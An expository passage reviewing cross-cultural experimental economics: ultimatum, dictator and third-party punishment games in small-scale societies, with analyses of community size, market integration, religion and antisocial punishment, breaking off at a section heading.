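The 2006 study by Henrich and colleagues covers 1,762 adults in 15 populations on five continents, including students at Emory University in the United States. In every population, fewer responders refused as the offer rose from nothing to half the stake. The populations differed greatly at an offer of 10 per cent, the lowest that costs anything to refuse. Fewer than 15 per cent of responders refused it among the Tsimane, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Samburu herders of Kenya, the Yasawa islanders of Fiji and the villagers of Isanga in Tanzania. More than 60 per cent refused it in four other populations.

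The article also reports that 56.5 per cent of all responders refused this offer, which is too high to fit those figures. Even if 15 per cent refused in the first five populations, everybody refused in the four strictest, and 60 per cent refused in each of the remaining six, the average would be only 55.7 per cent. The 56.5 per cent may be the share who accepted, in which case 43.5 per cent refused.

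A proposer who wanted only money would have done best to offer 10 per cent in eight of the populations and half in two others. Responders among the Au of Papua New Guinea, the Hadza and the Tsimane behaved much as they had in the first round, although the rules had changed.

In the third-party game, two-thirds of the onlookers were willing to pay to punish a divider who gave nothing. About 28 per cent of the Tsimane and the Hadza were willing, compared with over 90 per cent of the Gusii and the Maragoli, two farming peoples in Kenya. The Hadza figure may be too high. Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues (2007), in *More 'altruistic' punishment in larger societies*, note that several Hadza players probably misunderstood the game, and that without them the average minimum acceptable offer falls from 5.65 per cent of the stake to zero. If so, there is no evidence that Hadza onlookers punish at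 all, and the 2006 study's conclusion that every population shows some willingness to punish holds for refusing offers but perhaps not for punishment by third parties.

The table covers the 12 non-student populations that played all three games, from the smallest communities to the largest. For third parties, the minimum acceptable offer is the lowest gift they leave unpunished. The minimum offers come from the 2006 supplement by Henrich and colleagues, the community sizes from Marlowe and colleagues, and the dictator gifts from Barr and colleagues.

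| Population | People in a typical community | Minimum acceptable offer, responders (%) | Minimum acceptable offer, third parties (%) | Average dictator gift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33 | 17 | 6 | 26 |
| Shuar (Ecuador) | 100 | 7 | 19 | 35 |
| Yasawa (Fiji) | 104 | 6 | 5 | 35 |
| Sursurunga (Papua New Guinea) | 215 | 24 | 10 | 41 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 230 | 7 | 4 | 26 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 242 | 20 | 31 | 41 |
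| Isanga village (Tanzania) | 1,500 | 7 | 31 | 36 |
| Sanquianga (Colombia) | 1,900 | 12 | 24 | 47 |
| Samburu (Kenya) | 2,000 | 6 | 19 | 40 |
| Maragoli (Kenya) | 3,067 | 30 | 33 | 35 |
| Gusii (Kenya) | 3,580 | 38 | 41 | 33 |
| Accra (Ghana) | 2,000,000 | 13 | 26 | 42 |

A society can be strict in one game and lenient in the other. Isanga responders accepted nearly any offer, but onlookers in the same village often punished dividers who gave others less than a third. The Sursurunga did the opposite. Part of the difference comes from the price of punishing. Refusing an offer of 30 costs the responder 30, while an onlooker pays 10 whatever the divider gave. So a responder and an onlooker who dislike an unequal split to the same degree might choose differently.

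### How much depends on the population

In every population, some people refused more than others. Henrich and colleagues found that differences between populations accounted for 34.4 per cent of the variation in minimum acceptable offers among responders and 38.2 per cent among third parties. More than 60 per cent of the variation in each game was therefore among people of the same population.

The estimate for responders used 302 people in 12 populations. With so few people in each, chance differences between the averages would alone account for about 4 per cent of the variation. The estimate left out Accra and the Dolgan and Nganasan of Siberia because the researchers had no comparable figures on wealth there. When they dropped wealth from the analysis and included these groups, differences between populations accounted for 29.2 per cent of the variation.

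Demographic and economic differences between the populations explain part of this. When the analysis ignores which population people belong to, age, sex, schooling, household size, income and wealth together account for 15.8 per cent of the variation among responders and 11 per cent among third parties. Even if all of that variation lay between populations, it would be less than half of the 34.4 per cent for responders and less than a third of the 38.2 per cent for third parties.

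Schooling matters most among these characteristics. Ten more years of it are associated with a minimum acceptable offer about 14 points higher in the ultimatum game and 10 points higher in the third-party game. But when Henrich and colleagues compared people within the same population, the difference for responders fell to about 5 points, which could easily be chance. Schooling may therefore stand in for something else that varies between populations. The Gusii and the Maragoli, for example, averaged about 12 years of school and also punished most.

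The rest of the difference between populations may not be cultural. Nearly every population had its own researcher, so anything the researchers did differently despite the script would also show up as a difference between populations.

### Refusing too much

The Au again refused some offers of more than half the stake ("hyperfair" offers), as they and the Gnau had in the first round. The Sursurunga, who were new to the second round, also refused large offers. They live on an island far from the Au but share their custom of creating debts through unrequested gifts.

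The custom can't be the whole explanation, because such refusals also occur well outside Melanesia. In six of the 14 non-student populations, more people refused as the offer rose from 50 to 100 per cent of the stake, and in two of them about half or more refused the entire stake. Six of 13 is a fairer count, because experimenters in Missouri asked only for the lowest offer people would take. The highest offer people would accept averaged 83 per cent of the stake among the Sursurunga and 88 per cent in both Accra and the Colombian fishing communities of Sanquianga. Other experimenters had already reported refusals of hyperfair offers in Russia and China.

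A responder who refuses an offer of the whole stake gives up a day's wage, but cannot be doing so to hurt the proposer financially, because the proposer had kept nothing.

Henrich and colleagues looked for signs that these responders had misunderstood the game. If confusion explained the refusals, less educated players and those who needed more practice examples should have refused more hyperfair offers. Neither group did, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small effect. The third-party game was harder to explain, yet onlookers almost never punished hyperfair gifts in it. Confused players might have done so, even though it makes little sense to punish a divider who gives away 90 per cent and has only 10 left to lose. After the game, people who had refused large offers answered factual questions about it correctly and gave sensible reasons, such as "it was too much, I cannot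 accept that much."

The interviews are the best of this evidence, and together with the spread across six populations they make general confusion unlikely. The case against confusion is weaker for the Sursurunga. The researchers could not find a consistent upper limit in the answers of 20 responders, of whom ten were Sursurunga and five were Hadza. Barr and colleagues also report that 28 per cent of Sursurunga and 16 per cent of Hadza responders refused an equal split, which nobody in any other population did. A dislike of inequality could explain refusals of both very low and very high offers, but not refusals of half.

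### Do societies that punish more also give more?

Some theories of how punishment evolved hold that it keeps norms of generosity stable by leaving people who ignore the norm worse off. These theories predict that people will give more in societies where more people punish, even when nobody can punish them.

Henrich and colleagues tested this by comparing third parties' average minimum acceptable offer with the average dictator gift in the 12 populations. Where the minimum was 10 points higher, dictators gave 1.7 points more, though with so few populations the plausible range was 0.3 to 5.1 points. The estimate rose to 2.3 points (0.75 to 3.8) when the researchers gave larger samples more weight, and to 3.1 points (1.3 to 5.1) when they also allowed for differences between continents.

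The positive correlation between punishment and giving depends on two populations. It is 0.37 across the 12 populations in the table, where 1 would mean that the averages lie on a perfect rising line and 0 that they have no linear relationship. Without the Hadza and the Tsimane, who gave least and rarely punished, it falls to about −0.2. The Gusii punished most and gave less than average. Weighting and controls for continent may make the link more robust, but 12 populations are too few to settle the question.

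Refusals predict generosity even less well. The correlation between responders' minimum acceptable offers and dictator gifts is 0.14, with a plausible range that includes zero, and Barr and colleagues also found no relationship. Henrich and colleagues suggest that responders sometimes refuse offers out of revenge for a personal loss rather than to uphold a norm. Onlookers lose nothing when the divider is stingy, so their punishment is a better measure of how strongly people feel about the norm.

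### Larger communities punish more

In a camp of 30 people, everyone soon hears who was stingy, and neighbours can refuse to help that person later. Refusing requires no sacrifice and may even save them trouble. In a town of several thousand, a bad reputation does less harm because most of the people someone deals with have never heard of him. Norms there may depend more on people who are willing to pay to punish a stranger.

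Marlowe and colleagues tested this idea on the third-party results. They ranked the 12 societies by the size of a typical camp, village or town, and found that people in larger communities punished more. The correlation is 0.69 in the article's text and 0.73 in a figure caption. Ranking the societies by the size of the whole ethnic group gave a similar result. Controlling for region made the link slightly stronger.

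The Au and the Shuar do not fit, since their communities are small and their onlookers punished fairly often. Marlowe and colleagues point out that both peoples fought frequent wars until the last few decades, and that a group at war needs a way to make everyone take part. This is plausible, but they offered it only after seeing the results, and it rests on two cases. Accra is also a problem, because Marlowe and colleagues rank it as the largest community, with two million people, but the players there worked for firms with an average of 44 employees. Henrich and colleagues leave it out in their 2010 article for that reason.

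The 2010 article analyses the same experiments person by person, holding age, sex, schooling, income, wealth, household size, religion and market integration constant. For both responders and third parties, the model predicts that the most common minimum acceptable offer is zero in a community of 50 and half the stake in a community of 5,000, which is slightly larger than any in the data. The logarithm of community size predicts punishment better than size itself, so growing from 50 people to 500 has about the same effect as growing from 500 to 5,000. Henrich and colleagues had expected this, because theoretical work suggests that the effect of reputation weakens roughly with the logarithm of community size.

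The link between community size and punishment is more secure for third parties than for responders. In the table, third parties' minimum acceptable offer is 19 per cent or more in all six of the largest communities and 10 per cent or less in four of the six smallest. Responders show no such clear pattern, since people in Isanga and among the Samburu, with communities of 1,500 and 2,000, accepted almost anything. *Egypt Week* (2011), a post on the biologist's blog Lost in Transcription, reports that a later article by Marlowe's group on the same experiments concluded that responders punish about equally in small and large societies. The link between community size and refusals in the 2010 article may therefore depend on the characteristics that the model holds constant. All three articles use the same experiments, so their agreement about third parties isn't independent confirmation.

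*Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, a comparison of ethnographic records, found that people in egalitarian societies and those that do not store food tend to punish by damaging the offender's reputation, while societies that store food rely more on material penalties. This gives some separate support to the reasoning about small groups, although the study compared societies by how they are organised, not by population.

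### What a refusal shows

A responder may refuse a positive offer to defend a fair division, to get back at someone who insulted her, or to enjoy a stranger's loss, and the refusal looks the same in each case.

Researchers can separate these motives by looking at how people who refuse low offers divide money themselves. They could not do this with the field data, because nobody who played as dictator also played as an ultimatum responder. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, did it in two large experiments and found two kinds of people among those who refused. Some gave fairly as dictators, which suggests that they cared about fairness. Others were spiteful, punishing unfair proposers but being ungenerous themselves.

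The editorial *Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior in Economic Games* describes an experiment by Espín and colleagues in which impatient people were more likely both to make low offers and to refuse them. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) tested adults who had shown extraordinary altruism outside the laboratory and found that they punished unfair offers no more often than a comparison group. Scores on an altruism questionnaire did predict punishment, but the extraordinary altruists scored no higher than the comparison group.

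People also reject unfair offers when doing so cannot make the outcome fairer. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* (2012) describes an earlier experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues in which some responders did this even though it increased the inequality between the players and they could not communicate their refusal to the proposer. Anger or pride might explain these rejections, but enforcing a norm or teaching the proposer a lesson cannot.

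These findings matter for strong reciprocity, the theory that people are disposed to reward cooperators and punish norm violators at their own cost. Refusals in the ultimatum game are among the main evidence for it. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* disputes the inference from refusals to strong reciprocity, because if one preference for fairness produced both behaviours, the same people should punish unfairness and repay kindness. The presence of spiteful punishers alongside fair ones suggests that many punishers do not repay kindness. This does not refute the theory, since some people who refuse do behave as it predicts, but counting refusals cannot show how many.

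Third-party punishment is better evidence, because an onlooker has no loss of her own to avenge. It also helps to rule out simple malice. Paying 10 removes 30 from the divider whether he gave nothing or half, so an onlooker who only wanted to hurt him would punish an equal split as readily as a selfish one. According to Barr and colleagues, only 6 per cent of onlookers punished gifts of half or more, although 23 per cent of the Maragoli did. Envy is harder to rule out. When the divider keeps all 100, the onlooker, who has 50, can pay to cut the gap between them from 50 to 30. When he gives half, they have equal amounts. An onlooker who cared only about being poorer than the divider would therefore punish in much the same pattern as one who cared about the receiver.

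## Why societies differ: markets, shared work, religion and local conditions

The researchers began the first field round expecting ideas of fairness to depend partly on how people make a living. Someone who often deals with strangers, or who cannot hunt without help from other families, might learn to treat an unknown partner fairly. To test this, the researchers stood in a line to rank the societies by how much each one trades and cooperates.

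### Ranking the societies

At a team meeting, the field researchers discussed what each measure was meant to capture. Then they lined up, and each compared the society they had studied with those of the researchers on either side. Researchers swapped places if their societies were in the wrong order, until nobody needed to move. Each society's position in the line became its rank.

The researchers ranked the societies by payoffs to cooperation, meaning how far a society's livelihood depends on working with people outside the immediate family. The self-sufficient Machiguenga and Tsimane ranked lowest, in contrast to the whale hunters of Lamalera. They also ranked the societies by market integration, or how often people buy and sell. The Hadza ranked low because their lives would change little if markets disappeared, while the Orma, who trade livestock, ranked higher. Other rankings covered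 dealings with strangers, privacy and political complexity, meaning how much decision-making happens above the household.

In their 2005 article, Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that these rankings are subjective. A researcher who knows that people at his site made generous offers may remember them as more cooperative than they are. To check for this bias in the political complexity ranking, Henrich, who knew the experimental results, and Allen Johnson, an outside specialist who did not, ranked the societies separately. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.9. This check did not cover payoffs to cooperation. A ranking also gives only an order, so the gap between two adjacent societies could be large or tiny.

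Market integration, political complexity and settlement size rose together, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.91, so the team averaged the three ranks into one market index. Payoffs to cooperation had almost no correlation with it. The researchers then ran a regression, which finds the formula that best predicts one quantity from others:

average ultimatum offer (% of stake) = 26.1 + 2.1 × payoffs to cooperation + 1.2 × market index

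A society five places higher on both scales would therefore offer 5 × 2.1 + 5 × 1.2 = 16.5 points more, about half the gap between the project's lowest average offer (25 per cent) and its highest (57 per cent). Together the two rankings explain 47 per cent of the variance (a measure of spread) in average offers.

The analysis covers fewer than 20 groups, so the estimates are imprecise. The plausible range is roughly 0.6 to 3.6 points per place in the ranking for payoffs to cooperation and 0.1 to 2.3 for the market index. When the team combined payoffs to cooperation with one market-related ranking at a time, payoffs to cooperation still predicted offers reliably, while the market-related ranking fell just short of statistical significance. The first round's evidence is therefore somewhat stronger for shared work than for markets. Settlement size and political complexity make up two-thirds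 of the market index, so it could equally be a measure of a society's size and complexity.

Societies that trade and cooperate more might make higher offers only because their responders refuse offers more often. To check, the team added each group's income-maximising offer to the regression. This offer predicted almost nothing, and the effects of the two rankings remained large, although only nine groups had a usable figure for it.

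### Differences between groups but not between neighbours

In the first round, researchers found little sign that the villagers who traded most made the highest offers, although one might expect this if trade teaches people to be fair. A proposer's group explained about 12 per cent of the variance in individual offers. Sex, age, schooling and relative wealth did not predict offers once the researchers controlled for group.

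Within societies, wealth, schooling and wage work rarely predicted how people played. Wealth predicted play in only one of 12 data sets, a public goods game among Orma men. Schooling made no difference to offers among the Sangu, Orma, Mapuche, Au or Gnau, and among the Tsimane, people with less schooling offered slightly more. Wage work had no relationship with offers in six societies. The Orma were the clear exception, with wage workers offering more than others.

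Michael Gurven, who ran the Tsimane games, also compared five villages at different distances by river from San Borja, the only town where the Tsimane could buy goods or find paid work. Distance from the town predicted neither ultimatum offers nor public goods contributions, but a person's village was the best predictor of both. Among the Hadza, proposers in the largest camp, three times the size of the next largest, played much like university students, even though people move between camps all the time.

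One explanation, given by Henrich and colleagues, is that fairness towards strangers is a social norm, a rule that people in a community share. A villager who never goes to market would learn it from the same neighbours as one who goes every week, so trade would affect the whole community and comparing neighbours would not reveal its effect. Another possibility is that the groups differ in something nobody measured, which affects both trade and generosity. Individual trade may also have a modest effect that is hard to detect in samples of a few dozen people, most of whom live in similar ways.

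The Tsimane villages do not fit the first explanation well, because a norm that grows out of trade should be stronger in villages closer to town. Perhaps none of the villages traded enough for such a norm to develop, but that would be hard to distinguish from markets having no effect.

The 2005 article acknowledges that the direction of cause is unknown. Trading with strangers may make people fairer, but people who are already fair to strangers may also find it easier to trade. To find out, researchers would need a case where something unrelated to people's fairness changed how much they traded.

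### Counting purchased calories

In the second round, the researchers replaced the line of anthropologists with a measurement: the percentage of its calories that each household bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. They averaged this figure across each community, partly because a household's purchases vary from day to day and partly because they regard norms as belonging to communities.

The share of calories that people buy is a more objective measure than a ranking, but it counts only food. The Gusii do wage work but buy only 28 per cent of their calories, because they also farm. A Gusii worker with a garden may deal with more strangers than you would expect from this figure.

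These figures for 12 of the 15 populations come from the 2010 article by Henrich and colleagues and appear next to the average dictator gifts from the same round. "World religion" here means Christianity or Islam.

| Population | Calories bought (%) | Follow a world religion (%) | Average dictator gift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Au | 1 | 100 | 41 |
| Tsimane | 7 | 100 | 26 |
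| Yasawa | 21 | 100 | 35 |
| Shuar | 22 | 76 | 35 |
| Sursurunga | 24 | 100 | 41 |
| Gusii | 28 | 100 | 33 |
| Maragoli | 43 | 100 | 35 |
| Samburu | 69 | 66 | 40 |
| Isanga | 70 | 99 | 36 |
| Sanquianga | 82 | 84 | 47 |
| Accra | 100 | 97 | 42 |

The full analysis drew on 2,148 people, including those in rural Missouri, among the Orma, and among the Dolgan and Nganasan. It held constant community size and the same personal and household characteristics as the analysis of punishment, and gave these estimates:

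| Game | Points of the stake for each extra 1% of calories bought | Points for following a world religion | Predicted gap between the two extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 0.17 | 6.4 | 17 + 6.4 = 23.4 |
| Ultimatum | 0.098 | 10.4 | 9.8 + 10.4 = 20.2 |
| Third-party punishment | 0.11 | 0.45 | 11 + 0.45 = 11.5 |

The last column compares people who buy no food and follow a local religion with people who buy all their food and follow a world religion. In the dictator game, the second group is expected to give about 23 percentage points more of the stake, slightly more than the 21-point gap between the lowest and highest population averages (26 and 47 per cent).

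Most of the 23 points come from market integration, and that estimate is fairly precise. In the dictator game, its plausible range is about 0.10 to 0.24 points for each extra per cent of calories bought, or 10 to 24 points between buying no calories and buying all of them. The plausible range for religion in the same game runs from slightly below zero to more than 13 points.

Fear of punishment does not seem to explain the link with markets. Nobody can punish in the dictator game, where the link is strongest. In the regressions for the other two games, controlling for each population's average minimum acceptable offer did not change the market estimates.

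The formula gives changes from a baseline well above zero. Even the Hadza, who bought none of their food and had no world religion, gave about a quarter of the stake.

University students live in some of the most market-integrated places in the world, yet they give about as little as the Hadza and the Tsimane. Other adults in the same countries give more. In Hamilton, Missouri, nearly all dictators gave exactly half, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Fairness and Punishment Across Human Societies*, a summary of the book on the second round. Only 15 people in Hamilton played as dictators, but the gap between them and students is large. The link between markets and giving therefore depends on comparing non-student adults across societies.

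### Half of the variation, or a tenth of it

Market integration explains 52 per cent of the variation in average dictator gifts between the 15 populations. But the whole regression, including religion and all the other characteristics, explains only about 10 per cent of the variation between individuals. Averaging smooths out individual differences, so it is much easier to predict what the Tsimane give on average than what any one Tsimane person gives.

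Henrich and his collaborators reported in a 2012 reply that 10.5 per cent of the variation in dictator gifts lies between populations. If market integration explains 52 per cent of that share, it explains roughly 0.52 × 10.5 = 5.5 per cent of the variation between individuals. The same calculation for the first round gives 0.47 × 12 = 5.6 per cent for the two rankings together. Differences in how societies live thus predict a population's generosity well but an individual's poorly.

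The 52 per cent figure is uncertain, because it corresponds to a correlation of 0.72 with a plausible range from 0.4 to almost 1. The Au fit worst, since they buy 1 per cent of their food but give 41 per cent of the stake. The researchers added the Sursurunga to the second round to test whether the Au were an isolated case, and the Sursurunga were generous too. Market integration explains 58 per cent of the variation when Henrich and colleagues drop the Sursurunga, and 71 per cent when they drop the Au instead. They argue that two New Guinea populations out of 15 give the region too much weight. This is reasonable, but leaving out a population that fits badly will always improve the fit. New Guinea looks more like a real counterexample, where people are generous to strangers for reasons that have little to do with markets.

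Across the 12 populations in the table, the correlation between purchased calories and dictator gifts is 0.63. If the Hadza and the Tsimane are excluded, it falls to about 0.46, while the link between punishment and giving disappears.

The regression also cannot show whether a household that buys more food gives more than its neighbours. That would require comparing people only with others in the same population, which the researchers chose not to do because they reasoned that norms vary mainly between communities. The first round had made comparisons within societies and mostly found nothing.

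### Religion

The evidence for religion is much weaker. About 89 per cent of the players followed Christianity or Islam. In eight of the 15 populations everybody did, and only among the Hadza did nobody. The estimated effect of religion therefore depends on the Hadza and on minorities in a few other places. When Henrich and colleagues allowed for differences between continents, the effect of religion on offers disappeared, but the effect of markets remained. They call any conclusion about religion tentative.

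All of the Tsimane said they followed a world religion, yet they gave no more than the Hadza. The measure of religion may also be crude, because it records only which religion people name. The researchers suspect that many who answered "no religion" held local beliefs, since people who have met missionaries may take "religion" to mean Christianity. In the third-party punishment game, following a world religion made almost no difference to what dividers gave. Henrich and colleagues do not know why, or why people usually give less when an onlooker is watching.

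Comparisons of individuals show a difference in the same direction as the original estimate. *Divine Prosociality* (Ruberto, 2024) combined 39 dictator game experiments and found that believers gave more than non-believers. But belief may not be the cause, because people aren't randomly assigned to believe. Someone from a generous family, for example, might be more likely both to go to church and to share money.

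In *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality*, Purzycki and colleagues (2016) looked at what people believe about their gods instead of which religion they belong to. They studied 591 people in eight communities. Each player had 30 coins and two cups, one of them for a distant stranger of the same religion. For every coin, the player silently chose a cup and then rolled a die, which showed whether to use that cup or the other one. Nobody else could know which cup the player had in mind, so cheating was easy. Players who thought of their god as more knowing and more punishing put more coins in the distant stranger's cup.

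*Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (Lang and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to 2,228 people and added dictator games. Belief in a watchful, punishing god was again associated with greater generosity towards distant people of the same religion, while the results for people of other religions varied from place to place. Both projects measured beliefs without changing them, so the association may not be causal. A strict community, for example, might teach its members both to fear God and to be honest with strangers.

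### Villages of one people

Societies differ in both culture and living conditions, so comparing whole societies makes it hard to tell which of the two explains differences in cooperation. Lamba and Mace (2011), in *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations*, tried to separate them by studying a single culture. They ran a public goods game with money, and another game with salt, in 16 villages of the Pahari Korwa of India. Cooperation varied between villages by an amount they considered comparable to the variation Henrich's team had found between whole societies. They argued that local conditions such as village size may therefore explain differences that others had attributed to culture.

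Henrich and many of his collaborators replied in a short letter, *Culture does account for variation in game behavior* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2012), and published a longer version online (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2012). They objected to the claim that their project had mostly sampled one community per society. The first round had covered more than one community at eight of 15 sites, and the second at 11 of 16.

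They also objected to Lamba and Mace's comparison of two figures. Lamba and Mace had found that 4 per cent of the variation in money contributions lay between villages, and had compared this with the 12 per cent between societies in the first round, which is three times as much. The two figures also came from different games. Among the Tsimane, differences between villages made up 27 per cent of the variation in the public goods game but only about half as much, 13 per cent, in the ultimatum game. The 12 per cent from ultimatum offers might therefore correspond to about 24 per cent in a public goods game, six times the figure for the Korwa.

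The letter then divides the variation in the second round into differences between sites and differences between communities at the same site:

| Decision | Between sites (%) | Between communities at one site (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator gifts | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Ultimatum offers | 23.5 | 3.0 |
| Dividers' gifts with an onlooker | 10.0 | 4.3 |
| Responders' minimum acceptable offers | 29.5 | 1.8 |
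| Third parties' minimum acceptable offers | 37.9 | 2.8 |

Differences between sites are larger in every row. The ratio is a little over two to one for dictator gifts and more than 13 to one for third-party punishment, so where people live matters much more for what they will punish than for what they give.

Henrich and colleagues have the stronger case on the size of the differences, at least for these games, but their own Tsimane data support the other side. Differences between villages account for 13 per cent of the variation in ultimatum offers across five Tsimane villages, and differences between societies account for 12 per cent across 15 societies. Part of the Tsimane figure is probably due to chance, since only 70 Tsimane made offers. Still, a later study of nine Tsimane villages also found that a person's village predicted how they played, even after accounting for distance to market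 and village size.

Henrich and colleagues also criticise Lamba and Mace's explanation of the village differences. Lamba and Mace tried dozens of variables and found that age and the number of people invited to a festival predicted cooperation with money, while village size and the number of adult sisters living nearby predicted cooperation with salt. Nothing in their theory explains why sisters should matter for salt but not for money. With so many variables, a few will seem to predict cooperation by chance.

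The two sides disagree less in theory than their tone suggests. Henrich and colleagues accept that norms can develop in response to local conditions, so a correlation between those conditions and cooperation fits both accounts, which makes them hard to tell apart. If large villages cooperate less, each villager may be responding to the size of the village, or the village may have developed a norm to suit its size.

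A larger study of the same kind, *Cooperation is related to dispersal patterns in Sino-Tibetan populations*, involved 720 people in 36 villages. The researchers sorted the villages by how many women move away from their home community, which affects how many relatives live close together. Having relatives nearby could encourage cooperation or increase competition for resources. Play depended on dispersal, which supports the idea that family arrangements matter. But villages do not adopt their marriage customs at random either, so other differences between them may explain the result.

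### Which studies can identify a cause

Two much-cited studies of markets and morality since 2010, both described briefly in Posch and Raz's *Markets Make Humans WEIRDer* (2024), are also correlational. Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco found that people's occupations correlated with their honesty in experiments in 13 villages in Greenland. Enke found that, among pre-industrial societies, folklore with more market-related ideas also had different moral themes. Morality could be influencing market activity in both cases, since honest people may choose different jobs and societies with a certain moral outlook may take to trade more readily.

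The best evidence from a game played in the field comes from southern Ethiopia. In *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules*, Rustagi (2024) studied the Arsi Oromo, who herd livestock and had no trading centres before 1900. After conquering them, the emperor Menelik built military camps on sites that were easy to defend. People came to trade supplies with the soldiers and their families, and after Menelik's death the camps became markets. Some Arsi settlements thus ended up near a market and others far from one for reasons unrelated to trade.

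Rustagi compared people from the same clan who use the same market but live at different walking distances from it. In an anonymous public goods game, two players received 6 Ethiopian birr each. Each player decided how much to pay in for every whole amount, from 0 to 6, that the other might contribute. Someone who pays more whenever the other pays more is a conditional cooperator and gets a score of 1. Someone who always pays nothing is a free rider and gets 0. Because the players answered for every possible contribution, their scores don't depend on what they expected the other player to do.

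Living 1.1 hours further from the market lowered the score by 0.18. It was also associated with six fewer hours a month spent guarding the community's forest, which benefits everyone but takes up the guard's time, and with a shorter annual ban on grazing there. All three effects were between a fifth and a half of the average.

Rustagi traces the effect to livestock. A buyer cannot easily tell whether a cow is healthy, and no court will help him if the seller lied. Far from the market, people trade animals with neighbours whose reputations they know. Near the market, they often trade with strangers, and an honest reputation is worth less. They therefore rely more on shared standards of fair dealing.

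To test this, Rustagi looked at other markets, where buyers can check the quality of goods more easily. People living closer to those markets were richer and visited them more, but were no more cooperative. So the study supports the claim that people become more cooperative where they trade with strangers and cannot easily check what they are buying, but not that markets in general have this effect. This may be why distance to San Borja made no difference to the Tsimane, although nobody has tested that.

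The design's weak point is that history, rather than random assignment, determined who lived near a market, so people who wanted to trade could have moved closer. Rustagi argues that few did, because the Arsi believed that living on ancestral land gave them spiritual protection and did not like sharing their forests with newcomers. Rustagi also measured conditional cooperation, which differs from giving money to somebody who can do nothing in return.

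Posch and Raz also identify a cause, but without using games. As railways spread across the United States between 1850 and 1920, some counties gained easier access to distant markets. To separate the effect of market access from that of local prosperity, they also looked at changes in access caused by distant railway building. Greater access made people less attached to their local community, judging by the names they gave their children and whether they married within their own group. The effect appeared mainly among workers in industries closely tied to commerce. When families moved to counties with better market access, the names they gave later children also changed. This is good evidence that markets can change culture, but we can learn little from children's names about whether their parents would share a day's wage with a stranger.

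Laboratory experiments can assign people to a market at random, but only for an hour or so. Falk and Szech (2013) found that trading in a laboratory market made people less concerned about harm to third parties. Rustagi notes that Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir later attributed this to repeated play rather than to the market itself. That leaves little reason to think that trading briefly makes people more or less moral, and such experiments cannot show the effects of a lifetime of trading.

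Access to institutions may matter as well as access to buyers. *Property rights and prosocial behavior* studied a reform that registered individual rights to land and let owners sell it. Seven years later, cooperation and trust in games were higher in villages on paved roads and lower in isolated villages. People in the isolated villages appear to have thought the reform benefited the rich, who could reach the courts and offices. A change that encourages trade can therefore make some communities less cooperative.

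The most direct test is an experiment in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in which a lottery decided which villages got better access to a market. Jaravel, Ngoma and colleagues (2022) set out the plan in advance in *Markets and the Making of 'Modern' Sensibilities?*. A local charity offers villagers near the city of Kananga a weekly motorbike ride to the city's largest market. The researchers chose 300 villages and interviewed 14 people in each, 4,200 in all. A hundred villages got the rides and a hundred got nothing. According to the Association for Comparative Economic Studies' *Politics, Culture, and Values* (2026), a further group got rides to the city with an invitation to join a church group. Comparing this group with the market villages helps separate the effect of trading from that of visiting a city.

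The plan includes dictator games in which the receiver is either a relative or a stranger, and a game that gives people a chance to cheat. Some villagers sell from a fixed stall, where the same customers may come back, and others sell on the street. Street sellers should change more if markets make people fairer because they deal with strangers, while stallholders should change more if the reason is the need to keep a good reputation among regular customers.

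*How Market Access Shapes Wellbeing and Values* (Sievert, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) reported the first results in July 2026, on income, wellbeing and values but not the dictator games. Six months of weekly rides raised household income by 16 per cent, measured nine months after the rides ended. But people became less satisfied on average, probably because some in each village gained much more than others. They also came to see religious faith as less important and hard work as more important. The 2010 regression predicts the largest gifts from people who are both fully part of the market and members of a world religion, but in the Congolese villages market access weakened religion.

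## The same game in many countries

In the field studies, a different researcher worked in nearly every society, and the societies differed in almost every part of daily life, so it is hard to say why people played differently. Other researchers have given one game, with the same rules and wording, to people in many countries. Most of these players handle cash and have been to school. If they still play differently from country to country, the variation is not only between foragers and city dwellers.

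### Sixteen cities and ten rounds

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran public goods games with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, including Boston, Chengdu, Minsk, Riyadh and Muscat. They chose students because people of similar age, schooling and middle-class background are easier to compare across countries. Students played in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, and each token contributed to a common project returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group.

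The same four students played together for ten rounds and saw after each round what the others had contributed, so these were not one-shot games. A player who wants only money may contribute early to encourage the others, which makes contributions here weaker evidence against self-interest than those in a one-shot game. Herrmann and colleagues repeated the game to see whether groups in different places would settle at different levels of contribution.

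Students played the game in two versions, one without punishment and one with it. In the second, each student could assign up to ten deduction points to every other member of their group after seeing the contributions. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target, who did not learn who had assigned it.

This punishment can make it in a member's self-interest to contribute. Students in Boston spent an average of 2.74 tokens punishing each member who had contributed at least 11 tokens fewer than they had. If three full contributors each spend that much on a member who kept everything, and each token spent takes 3 from him, he loses about 3 × 2.74 × 3 = 25 tokens. Keeping his 20 tokens instead of contributing them gained him only 20 − 8 = 12. Punishing can also be in the punisher's self-interest, since a punisher recovers each token spent if the group contributes 2.5 tokens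 more in later rounds.

Students in every city punished group members who had contributed less than they had, and the amounts differed only slightly between cities. The cities differed much more in how much students punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rarest in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and most common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some cities, students punished high contributors as harshly as free riders.

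Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions. City averages ranged from about 25 to 58 per cent of the tokens without punishment, and from 29 to 90 per cent with it. Low contributors usually contributed more after being punished, but the increase was smaller in cities where high contributors were punished too, with a correlation of −0.87 across the 16 cities. In some cities, being able to punish did not raise cooperation at all. Students punished contributors more in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of things like tax evasion.

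### Why punish a contributor?

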